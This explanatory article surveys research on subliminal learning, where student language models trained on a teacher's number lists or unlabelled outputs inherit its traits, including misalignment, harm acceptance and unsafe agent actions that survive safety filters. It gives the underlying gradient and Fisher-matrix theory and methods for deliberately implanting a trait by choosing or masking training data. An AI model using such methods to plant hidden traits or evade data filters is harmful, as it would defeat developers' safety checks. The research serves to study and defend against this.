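# When imitating a model's outputs copies its dispositions beyond the imitated task

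## What does it mean to copy more than the imitated task?

In machine learning, distillation means training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a smaller or cheaper model that does what a larger one does. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that students sometimes pick up more than the task they imitate, even when the task is so narrow that one would expect them to learn little else. They prompted a language model to favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the model on those lists. The second copy came to favour owls too. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press notice, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the findings mean that developers need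 more thorough safety checks.

The carrier task is the task on which the student imitates the teacher, here writing number lists. A trait is a disposition of the teacher that appears on prompts outside the carrier task, here a preference for owls.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A neural network turns an input into outputs by a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, its weights. A network that sorts images into ten classes ends in ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

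$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. A language model has one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from the resulting probabilities and adding it to the text.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Many outputs depend on the same weights, so a step that corrects one output usually shifts others too, and subliminal learning is possible only because of this.

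Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain information. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Hard labels, which give only the chosen answer, omit this information. Soft labels keep all the teacher's probabilities, and Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature so that the small ones would affect the student's training. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67.

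They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after they corrected a single offset on the output for "3". It could learn about threes from the other digits, because each of those images came with the teacher's probability that it was a 3. Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data has no such obvious source of information about what the student picks up.

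In hard-label distillation of a language model, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. In soft-label distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position, and the teacher doesn't have to write the text. In the on-policy distillation that Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the likelihoods of the tokens in them. With soft labels, filtering the text may not be enough to remove a trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that soft labels can expose a student to the teacher's probabilities for animal names even where the text mentions no animal.

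Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already has its general abilities. Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so experimenters often turn to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, while $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. At rank $r = 8$, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

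### Three routes from teacher to student

The simplest way for a student model to pick up a teacher's trait is to train on data that display it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on records of a software agent's actions, after a filter had removed destructive commands. In a test that called for deletion, the student of a teacher that preferred reversible actions chose the reversible action on 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the baseline. But the filter had left the reversible actions in that teacher's records, and the paper acknowledges that this preference "may be ordinary imitation".

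A student may also generalize from content that relates to the trait but doesn't show all of it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, emergent misalignment, from the original study by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code framed as educational, so the effect evidently depended on what the examples meant.

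In subliminal learning, the data have no semantic link to the trait. This can be hard to establish, even when the data are only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) observe that a model with a preference for cats might write more nines, because cats proverbially have nine lives. Its number lists would then refer faintly to cats, and a student could pick up the preference by association. They call such a shift in the teacher's output semantic, and call a shift non-semantic when it comes from accidental connections inside the network that correspond to nothing in the world.

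The routes are hard to tell apart outside the laboratory. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained teacher models either to accept or to avoid harm to people, then trained students on the teachers' correct answers to ordinary reasoning questions. The students' choices in unrelated scenarios generally shifted in the same direction as their teachers'. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals, though step-by-step prose can surely carry more faint meaning than a row of digits can. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind investigates why traits of its Gemini models survive the filtering of fine-tuning data. The candidate explanations include mild examples of the trait that slip past the filter, subliminal learning, and the trained model's tendency to adopt whatever overall character best fits the data.

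### The number-list experiment

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists. The procedure is still well documented, because van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran it with the original code in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed it closely in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

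The experimenters start from a reference model, for instance Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation: "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Then they ask the teacher for something unrelated, typically by giving it the numbers 378, 232, 489 and 550 and asking for more random three-digit numbers, separated by commas.

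In the rerun by van der Weijden and colleagues, each teacher produced 30,000 continuations of up to ten numbers. A filter discarded any that contained too many numbers or anything other than properly separated numbers, and the experimenters kept 10,000 of the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the reference model, without the animal prompt, and was trained on those 10,000 lists with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. This is hard-label distillation, so the training data included the digits but not the probabilities the teacher assigned to them.

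Finally, the experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal. Nief and colleagues asked 50 questions, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the target word.

The resulting shift can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues replaced animals with politicians, a Qwen student of an ordinary teacher named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student of the Trump-prompted teacher named him in about 78%. Students can also shift away from the teacher's preference. Qwen students of teachers prompted to favour elephants, dogs or tigers named the favoured animal less often than the comparison student did.

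### The digit-classifier experiment

A language model produces digits and animal names through the same output layer, which makes it hard to distinguish the carrier task from the trait. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason in *Learning Through Noise* for working with Cloud and colleagues' other experiment, which uses a small digit classifier whose outputs fall into two separate groups.

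The version that Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and ends in 13 logits. Ten of these stand for the digits 0 to 9. The other three, the auxiliary outputs, stand for nothing. In the notation of Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, both groups are readouts of the same internal representation $g(x)$ of the image $x$:

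$$z(x) = W_z\,g(x), \qquad h(x) = W_h\,g(x)$$

Here $z$ holds the class logits and $h$ holds the auxiliary logits. The teacher trains on labelled MNIST digits with a loss that depends only on $z$, so its auxiliary readout $W_h$ stays at its random initial values. The auxiliary logits still change because training changes $g$.

The student starts from the same weights the teacher had before training. It trains on images of random noise, and its loss compares only its three auxiliary logits with the teacher's. Kitkana and Arora then tested the student on real digits, using its ten class logits, which the loss had not included. Over 100 runs, it classified 55.3% of the digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

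To match the auxiliary outputs on noise, the student has to change $g$, and it does so roughly as the teacher did. Its class readout $W_z$ still has the starting values it shared with the teacher, so it still works on the new representation. When Brockers and colleagues gave the student a fresh random $W_z$, accuracy stayed at chance no matter how many auxiliary outputs they added.

The digit-classifier experiment rules out hidden meaning more convincingly than the number lists do, since noise images and unlabelled outputs do not refer to anything. In other respects, it is less like language-model distillation. The "trait" is a skill, and the student is trained to match the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a student trained on number lists learns only from samples.

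### What an experiment has to control for

Fine-tuning on ten thousand number lists may alter a model's answers about animals no matter who wrote the lists. The basic control is therefore a second student with the same kind of prompts, the same filter and the same training, whose lists come from a teacher without the trait. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, define transfer of a trait $\tau$ as the difference between the two:

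$$\Delta_\tau = s_\tau(S^\tau) - s_\tau(S^\tau_{\text{ref}})$$

The score $s_\tau$ measures how strongly a model shows the trait, $S^\tau$ is the student of the teacher with the trait, and $S^\tau_{\text{ref}}$ is the control student. Hadley and Gultepe instead use the change from the untrained model as their main measure, which includes any effect of training on numbers by itself.

If the teacher got its trait through fine-tuning, the control teacher needs a comparable amount of fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues use a placebo teacher fine-tuned on documents that do not mention animals. Tang and Yen also hold the carrier content fixed by keeping only questions that all their teacher variants answered correctly at least once, so every student trains on the same questions with correct answers.

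The test prompts must not mention the trait, and some should be on topics where the trait would be irrelevant. Tang and colleagues, for example, measure the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts. This shows whether a student has only become more likely to say "bear" everywhere. In their number-list experiments, the effect was much stronger on questions about preferences than on these unrelated prompts.

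Even a student that passes may have acquired something other than the teacher's exact preference. Dong and colleagues found that a teacher prompted to favour tigers can produce a student that favours lions, so they also compare the target with its strongest rival. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) scores each teacher trait against a whole set of possible student answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that earlier preference studies used teachers that favour the animal, so they cannot distinguish a preference for owls from a readiness to mention them. Using a teacher prompted to dislike owls would distinguish the two. In the rerun by van der Weijden and colleagues, only about half of the animal-trained Qwen students' replies were clean answers to the question, compared with about 99% for the control, which gives the doubt some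 support.

Results also vary a lot by chance, so testing one student per teacher gives only weak evidence. In the agent study, removing one of 1,200 records changed one student's measured transfer from 8.8% to 27.8%, which the paper treats as a sign of how much results differ between random seeds.

### Moving toward the teacher and acquiring the trait

"The student moved toward the teacher" is a claim about weights or internal activations, while "the student acquired the trait" is a claim about behaviour on prompts outside the carrier task. As Brockers and colleagues summarize it, the one-step theorem of Cloud and colleagues shows that a gradient step on the teacher's outputs, taken from a shared starting point, does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Showing that the student also acquires the trait requires a further condition on how the teacher acquired it.

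A network with two weights is enough to show that a student can move closer to its teacher while its score on the teacher's trait falls. Suppose that teacher and student both start at (0, 0), that training took the teacher to (3, 1), and that the trait grows with the second weight alone. If the student moves to (1, −1), its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 2.83, but its trait score drops below its starting value. Li and colleagues make the same objection to comparisons of weights in general. Such comparisons can show that a student is approaching its teacher overall, but not how training on one output changes a different one.

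A student language model can also move toward its teacher without acquiring a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made teachers by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations. Some vectors represented a recognizable style, such as talking like a pirate, and others were random. The students learned the vector in every case, but they acquired a trait only when the vector was semantically meaningful.

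Successful imitation on the carrier task does not prove transfer either. Kitkana and Arora repeated the digit experiment, but whenever a training step would also have improved digit classification, they removed the part of the step responsible. The student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, with training curves that looked identical, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%.

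## When does a training step on one behaviour change another?

We can use a rule from basic calculus to identify the component that Kitkana and Arora removed from the student's training steps. The rule applies to any two quantities that depend on the same weights.

### The first-order rule

Collect all the weights of a network in one long vector $\theta$. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta)$, such as the mismatch between student and teacher on number lists. Let $t(\theta)$ be a trait score, for instance the log-probability that the model answers "owl" to a question about its favourite animal. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function changes by its gradient times the distance moved, so

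$$t(\theta-\eta\nabla L)-t(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla t\cdot\nabla L$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a network has two weights, with a loss gradient of (3, −1) and a trait gradient of (−1, 2). The inner product is −5, so a step of size 0.01 raises the trait score by about 0.05, even though the loss has no term for the trait. If the inner product is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the trait score stays the same to first order.

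The sign of the inner product depends on how one measures the trait. Kitkana and Arora use the classification loss on real digits, which falls as the student improves, so in their experiment a positive inner product means that a training step helps the student classify digits.

The rule leaves out curvature, so it works for small steps but can fail for large ones. Halving the step halves the predicted change and cuts the leading error term to a quarter. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step separately for each weight, but the rule still holds if the actual step replaces $-\eta\nabla L$.

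Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. For each of 1,000 training examples, they used the gradients to predict how much one training step would change a trait score, then took the step and measured the change. They correlated both the predicted and measured changes with the example's preference gap, which is how much more probable the trait prompt makes the example than neutral prompts do. For malicious responses in Llama, the correlation was 0.274 for the predicted change and 0.272 for the measured change. For owl preference in Llama, the correlations were 0.047 and 0.048. The predicted and measured correlations were equally close in the two Qwen settings.

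Matching correlations with a third quantity are only indirect evidence that two numbers agree, but they would be surprising in all four settings if the rule were failing. The correlations are also low, so how strongly the teacher's prompt favours a particular list is a poor predictor of how one training step on that list changes the trait. Liu and colleagues found a much clearer relation when they trained on groups of similar lists for 200 steps.

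### The cross-kernel

The rule becomes more informative when one splits the loss gradient into its parts. Let $h_j(x_u)$ be the carrier outputs on a training input $x_u$, and let $z_i(x_o)$ be some other output on a test input $x_o$. The loss depends on the weights only through the carrier outputs, so the chain rule gives

$$\Delta z_i(x_o)\;\approx\;-\eta\sum_j K_{ij}(x_o,x_u)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j},\qquad K_{ij}(x_o,x_u)=\nabla z_i(x_o)\cdot\nabla h_j(x_u)$$

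$K$ is the cross-kernel. The factor $\partial L/\partial h_j$ measures how sensitive the training loss is to each carrier output, and $K_{ij}$ determines how much correcting that output changes the other output. The teacher affects only the first factor. The cross-kernel depends on the student's weights and the two inputs, so the same correction to the same carrier output can have different side effects in different networks.

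Li and colleagues use the cross-kernel to explain the digit experiment. A weight in the auxiliary readout $W_h$ has no effect on the class logits, so it adds nothing to the inner product, and the same goes for a weight in the class readout $W_z$ and the auxiliary logits. Everything must pass through the shared layers that compute the internal representation $g$:

$$K(x_o,x_u)=W_z\,J_g(x_o)\,J_g(x_u)^{\top}\,W_h^{\top}$$

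Here $J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian of $g$, a table whose rows are the gradients of $g$'s components with respect to the shared weights. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the student. When they froze the shared layers and trained only the auxiliary readout, accuracy on digits was 8.37%, the same as without distillation. When they froze both readouts and trained only the shared layers, accuracy reached 73.11%, close to the 75.16% of a normally trained student.

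Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a training step can change the logits without changing the answer. Li and colleagues show that when a student does not yet prefer any class, the log-probability of a class changes by the shift in its own logit minus the average shift over all classes. To make "4" the more likely answer, a step on noise images has to raise the logit for "4" more than the others. Likewise, if training on numbers raises a student language model's logits for all animals by the same amount, the student gains no favourite among them.

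### Why unrelated gradients still overlap

Noise images and handwritten digits, or number lists and animals, have almost nothing to do with each other in the weights. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in a space of $p$ dimensions is a sum of $p$ small terms with random signs. It is zero only if the terms cancel exactly, but they usually leave a remainder of typical size $1/\sqrt{p}$. This is roughly 0.0019 for the classifier that Kitkana and Arora trained, which has about 270,000 weights, and about 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights.

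The gradients of different losses on a single network run through the same hidden units, so they are not random directions. Kitkana and Arora measured the cosine between the gradients of the auxiliary loss and the digit loss throughout training, over 100 runs, and found an average of 0.0075, or an angle of about 89.6 degrees. This average is about four times the typical size of the cosine between random directions, whose positive and negative values would average close to zero. The comparison is rough, because real gradients vary along far fewer directions than a network has weights. This makes larger chance overlaps likely, but it would not make them consistently positive.

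Removing this small overlap was enough to keep Kitkana and Arora's student at chance. The cosine measures only the angle between the two gradients. The first-order rule also multiplies by their lengths, and small effects with the same sign add up over a training run.

### The first step of an imitating student

For two arbitrary behaviours, the inner product can be positive or negative. Imitation is a special case because the student's loss depends on how training changed the teacher's weights.

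Suppose that teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$ and training moves the teacher to $\theta_0+D$, where $D$ is the teacher displacement. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the carrier logits at $\theta_0$, with one row for each logit. To first order, the teacher's carrier logits then differ from the student's by $JD$. Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that, for a squared-error loss, the student's first step is proportional to $J^{\top}JD$, because backpropagation multiplies this difference by $J^{\top}$.

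When the student learns from soft labels, the loss compares probabilities instead of logits, and a weighting by the current probabilities $q$ enters between the two Jacobians:

$$\Delta\theta_S\;\approx\;\eta\,F D,\qquad F=\operatorname{average}_x\; J_x^{\top}\left(\operatorname{diag}(q_x)-q_xq_x^{\top}\right)J_x$$

The average is over the carrier inputs $x$, and $F$ is the carrier task's Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of weight change alters the model's probabilities on that task. With hard labels, the student takes the same step on average, because a token sampled from the teacher's probabilities gives the soft-label gradient plus noise that averages to zero. Filtering out some of the teacher's outputs changes this step slightly, because it changes the distribution the student imitates.

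The inner product of this first step with the teacher displacement is

$$D\cdot\Delta\theta_S\;\approx\;\eta\,D^{\top}FD\;=\;\eta\,\operatorname{average}_x\;\operatorname{Var}_{k\sim q_x}\left[(J_xD)_k\right]\;\ge\;0$$

The term $(J_xD)_k$ is the amount by which the displacement changes logit $k$ on input $x$. Its variance across the possible outputs is nonnegative for any input. The variance is zero only if the displacement shifts all the logits equally on each carrier input, which leaves the teacher's probabilities there unchanged to first order.

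Half of $D^{\top}FD$ also approximates the KL divergence between the starting model and the teacher on the carrier task. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and here it grows with the square of the displacement, while a trait score grows in proportion to the displacement. If the teacher had moved a tenth as far in the same direction, the divergence would be a hundredth as large, but the teacher's trait would be about a tenth as strong. A very close match on the carrier task is therefore weak evidence that two models share their other behaviour.

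*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same geometry to the ability a student is meant to learn. Over the first 30 checkpoints of 25 training runs, accuracy rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and linear fits accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation. The slope depended on how closely the update's direction matched the gradient of the score, with both scaled by the Fisher matrix.

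### The theorem of Cloud and colleagues

The one-step theorem of Cloud and colleagues depends on this non-negative product. As Brockers and colleagues restate it, if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own update. The product is positive except in a set of cases with probability zero. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, add that the step must be "sufficiently small" and that the result holds in expectation, for any distribution of training inputs. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem also idealizes the teacher by assuming it has taken only one step.

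The theorem is remarkable for the range of inputs it covers, which includes noise images and number lists as well as photographs. The exceptional cases may be less unusual than "probability zero" suggests, though, because a network's design can produce them. For example, if the teacher in the digit experiment had trained only its class readout $W_z$, its auxiliary outputs would not have changed, and the student would have had nothing to learn from them.

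Zhang and Chen read the theorem as a local result about the student's first update. They note that even this update points along the teacher displacement only if the displacement changes the carrier outputs. The theorem does not guarantee "transfer", although Chauhan and Shah say it does.

There is one behaviour for which movement toward the teacher does imply transfer. Suppose the teacher took a single gradient step on its own loss $L_T$, so that $D=-\eta_T\nabla L_T$. By the first-order rule, the student's first step changes that loss by

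$$\Delta L_T\;\approx\;\nabla L_T\cdot\eta FD\;=\;-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,D^{\top}FD\;\le\;0$$

The student either improves at whatever the teacher trained on or gets no worse. In the digit experiment, $L_T$ is the classification loss, so the theorem covers exactly the "trait" that experimenters measure.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the class logits. The cross-kernel appears once in the student's step and once, transposed, in the teacher's, and a matrix times its own transpose cannot reverse the direction of a correction. But they assume that the teacher trained on one image and that the student is tested on the same image. With many training images, the guarantee covers the teacher's average loss, and the student may still get worse on particular images. If the teacher takes many steps, $D$ need not point along its initial gradient. The inequality for $L_T$ then no longer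 follows, although $D^{\top}FD$ remains non-negative.

### A student that approaches its teacher and loses the trait

Worrying traits are often by-products of training, like the toxic answers of models trained on insecure code. If a trait's score has gradient $g$, the student's first step changes that score by $\eta\,g^{\top}FD$. This change can be negative even when the score rose in the teacher, because the teacher's increase requires only that $g^{\top}D$ be positive.

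The earlier two-weight example simply placed the student at a point where its trait score had fallen. An imitation step can produce the same result. Again both models start at (0, 0) and the trait score is the second weight, but training now takes the teacher to $D=(2,1)$, so the teacher's trait has risen from 0 to 1. Let the carrier task have the Fisher matrix

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad FD=\begin{pmatrix}2-0.9\\-1.8+1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

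The inner product of $FD$ with $D$ is $2.2-0.8=1.4$, so the student moves toward the teacher, as the theorem requires. A step of size 0.1 takes the student to (0.11, −0.08) and reduces its distance from the teacher from 2.24 to 2.18. But its trait score falls from 0 to −0.08, further from the teacher's score of 1.

The Fisher matrix's off-diagonal entries cause this. They make the carrier task nineteen times as sensitive to a change that raises one weight and lowers the other as to an equally large change that raises both. The teacher's outputs therefore show most clearly that its first weight is larger than its second. The student corrects this difference first, by raising its own first weight and lowering its second. If the off-diagonal entries were closer to zero than −0.5, the second weight would rise from the start.

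The theorem holds for the teacher's objective in this example. If $D$ came from a single gradient step, the teacher was training to increase a multiple of $2\theta_1+\theta_2$. With a step of size 0.1, the student increases $2\theta_1+\theta_2$ by 0.14. An experimenter who tested both behaviours would see the student progress on the teacher's training task but move in the opposite direction on the by-product.

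This describes only the first training step, and further training could bring the trait back up. The example also doesn't show how often real carrier tasks have such a Fisher matrix.

### How much transfers, and from which teachers

A non-negative effect may be too small to notice. This happened in an experiment by Zhang and Chen, even though the teacher's training included the trait. They trained a network to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They made the teacher by training that network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped but the digit labels correct. They made the student by training a copy of the original network to match only the teacher's ten digit logits, on digit images. They measured how often the student confused trousers with sandals.

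In two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost nothing transferred. In a plain network with a single hidden layer of four units, the student's rate of swapped answers was 41% (±16 points) of the teacher's, and this percentage was lower in wider networks of the same kind. In simulated quantum networks, the main subject of the work, it was about 95%.

To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen define a quantity they call susceptibility:

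$$\chi=\frac{g\cdot D_{\text{pub}}}{g\cdot D}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the trait, and $D$ is the part of the teacher's displacement due to the swapped labels. $D_{\text{pub}}$ is, apart from a small numerical correction, the smallest weight change that would produce the same first-order change in the digit logits. A $\chi$ near zero means that the digit outputs contain almost no information about the part of the displacement that matters for the trait. The estimates were effectively zero for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the plain network and 0.73 for the quantum network. They rank the three designs correctly, but 0.11 is well below the 41% that the plain network passed on, so $\chi$ is better for comparing networks than for predicting how much they pass on.

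The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have moved. In most number-list experiments they have not, because the teacher is the original model with a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) presents it as a puzzle that the effect appears both with fine-tuned teachers and with prompted ones, which involve "no teacher weight change". With $D=0$, the formula $\eta FD$ gives no step. The student still has something to learn, because its own outputs lack the effect of the prompt. Blank and colleagues treat that effect as a shift in the teacher's internal activations. The first-order rule still applies to the student's gradient, but the theorem no longer guarantees the gradient's direction.

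### Choosing random numbers without a teacher

The first-order rule does not require a teacher. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) used it to change a model's stated favourite animal with numbers that no model had written.

They took 19,990 prompts that ask for the continuation of a number list and filled the replies with uniform random numbers between 0 and 999. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on all of these numbers. At the trained copy's weights, they computed the gradient of the loss on answering "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals. Some numbers might make the model name any animal more readily, so they subtracted the average of the corresponding gradients for 16 other animals to find numbers that favour elephants in particular. Each random number's influence is the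 inner product of its own gradient with this difference. It is a first-order estimate of how far training on that number would push the model toward elephants.

Finally, they went back to the original model and trained it for one pass through the data (one epoch) with some of the numbers masked. A masked number stays in the text but is left out of the loss, so the model does not learn to predict it. They ran each condition with five random seeds and tested each student on 200 questions, drawn from 1,038 ways of asking for a favourite animal.

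Before training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. Training with random masks left the rate at 18% to 21%. When Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers with the most anti-elephant influence, the rate rose to 80%, and when they masked the most pro-elephant numbers instead, it fell to about zero. The same procedure worked for several other animals:

| Target animal | Named before training | Named after masking the 27% of numbers most opposed to it |
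|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

It worked much less well for animals that the model rarely chooses. Snake, dragon and orangutan reached only 6% to 8%, and the figure for polar bear hardly changed.

The first-order rule can explain these results. Each number pushes the model slightly toward elephants or slightly away from them, and over the whole random list the pushes roughly cancel. Masking the numbers that push one way lets the pushes the other way add up. If so, the effect should not depend on a few special numbers, and Long and Paulo found that it did not. They sorted the numbers by influence into ten equal groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1%, when they masked the most pro-elephant group, to 50%, when they masked the most anti-elephant one. Masking more of the anti-elephant numbers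 strengthened the effect only up to a point. The rate was 22% with 1% of the numbers masked, 92% with half masked, and 83% with 90% masked.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes a related way of selecting existing data. The method starts with pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, a common type of training data for chatbots, and removes any plainly related to the trait. It then keeps the pairs for which a trait prompt most increases the model's preference for the better response. Each pair favours the trait only slightly, but the effects should add up when a model is trained on many of them. The target traits included animal preferences, misalignment and a habit of answering in another language, although the selected data were all in English. This method needs only the model's probabilities, whereas Long and Paulo's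 needed gradients.

Neither method shows that an ordinary teacher would transmit the same trait. Long and Paulo used the gradient of the answer they wanted to change, so all the information about elephants entered through their choice of masks. They also tested only the model's stated favourite, which is much narrower than a general disposition.

A more serious limitation for the theory is that the gradients at the starting weights, which the one-step theorem uses, were a poor guide to what would increase the trait over a single epoch. When Long and Paulo calculated the influences at those weights, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the elephant rate only to about 25% to 28%, compared with 80% or more for the best masks based on the trained copy. Masking the pro-elephant numbers still lowered the rate sharply. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between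 runs of the same recipe with different seeds or data order. The method worked best on models that represent a multi-digit number as a single token. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and write that they are "unsure why this works".

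## What does the student end up with if training stays linear?

Long and Paulo's masking experiment shows that the effect of a first training step can poorly predict the effect of a whole epoch. Linearized training is an approximation in which a network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, so one can calculate all the later steps as well as the first.

### From one step to many

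The student's first step is $\eta FD$, where $D$ is the teacher displacement and $F$ is the carrier task's Fisher matrix. After $k$ steps the student has moved by $\Delta_k$, so the remaining gap is $D-\Delta_k$. The same argument then gives the next step:

$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta F(D-\Delta_k)$$

To solve this, split $D$ along the eigenvectors of $F$. An eigenvector is a direction that $F$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretching factor. Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the carrier probabilities. A direction with a large $\lambda$ is steep and one with a small $\lambda$ is flat. Each step multiplies the gap along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $k$ steps the student has recovered this fraction of the teacher displacement in that direction:

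$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

The formula assumes soft labels and a constant $F$. It also requires $\eta\lambda$ to stay below 2, because with larger steps each update overshoots by more than the last.

In the two-weight example from the previous section, $F$ has eigenvalue 1.9 along (1, −1) and 0.1 along (1, 1). The teacher displacement (2, 1) is the sum of 0.5 × (1, −1) and 1.5 × (1, 1). The trait score is the second weight, so the steep part of the displacement contributes −0.5 to the teacher's trait and the flat part contributes 1.5. With a step size of 0.5, the student's trait after $k$ steps is

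$$-0.5\,(1-0.05^k)+1.5\,(1-0.95^k)$$

| Steps | Steep part recovered | Flat part recovered | Student's weights | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | (0.55, −0.40) | −0.40 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 34% | (1.00, 0.00) | about 0 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | (1.88, 0.88) | 0.88 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | (2, 1) | 1 |

An experimenter who stopped training after one step would report that the trait had reversed, and one who stopped after eight would report no transfer, even though the KL divergence on the carrier task had fallen by 86%. The student still has most of the flat part to learn at that point, but this is hard to tell from the carrier loss because flat directions barely affect it.

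### Directions that leave the carrier outputs unchanged

If $\lambda=0$, the recovered fraction stays at zero forever. Moving the weights in such a direction leaves the carrier probabilities unchanged to first order, so the direction is invisible in the training data. The student therefore ends at

$$\Delta_\infty=PD$$

where $P$ is the projection that keeps the visible part of a displacement and removes the rest.

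If the eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 0 instead of 0.1, the student ends at (0.5, −0.5), with a trait of −0.5. It matches the teacher perfectly on the carrier task, and its weights are slightly closer to the teacher's than when it started, but further training will not raise the trait. If the eigenvalue is 0 along (1, −1) instead, the student ends at (1.5, 1.5), and its trait is 1.5 times the teacher's.

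$PD$ is the same as $D_{\text{pub}}$ in Zhang and Chen's susceptibility $\chi$, apart from a numerical correction. So if training is linear, $\chi$ is the share of the teacher's trait that the student ends up with. It is −0.5 in the first case above and 1.5 in the second. Zhang and Chen's plain network passed on a far larger share of the trait than its estimated $\chi$, so either its training or its rate of swapped answers was not linear in the weights.

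Each carrier output on each input reveals at most one direction. For the digit classifier, Li and colleagues derive a cap on what one noise image can transmit, set by the number of auxiliary outputs. The student's accuracy on digits rose sharply as they added outputs, then levelled off between five and ten. Random noise transferred more than real digits did, while images with shuffled pixels or a single constant value transferred even less than real digits or failed altogether. Li and colleagues think real digits transfer less than noise because they activate a narrower range of the network's features, which leaves more directions invisible.

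The ordering was similar in Qwen2.5-7B. A student named the cat in 90.8% of its answers after training on a cat-loving teacher's number lists, in 63.1% after training on its gibberish, and in 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions. This is weaker evidence about visibility, because the prompt about cats may also change some kinds of the teacher's text more than others.

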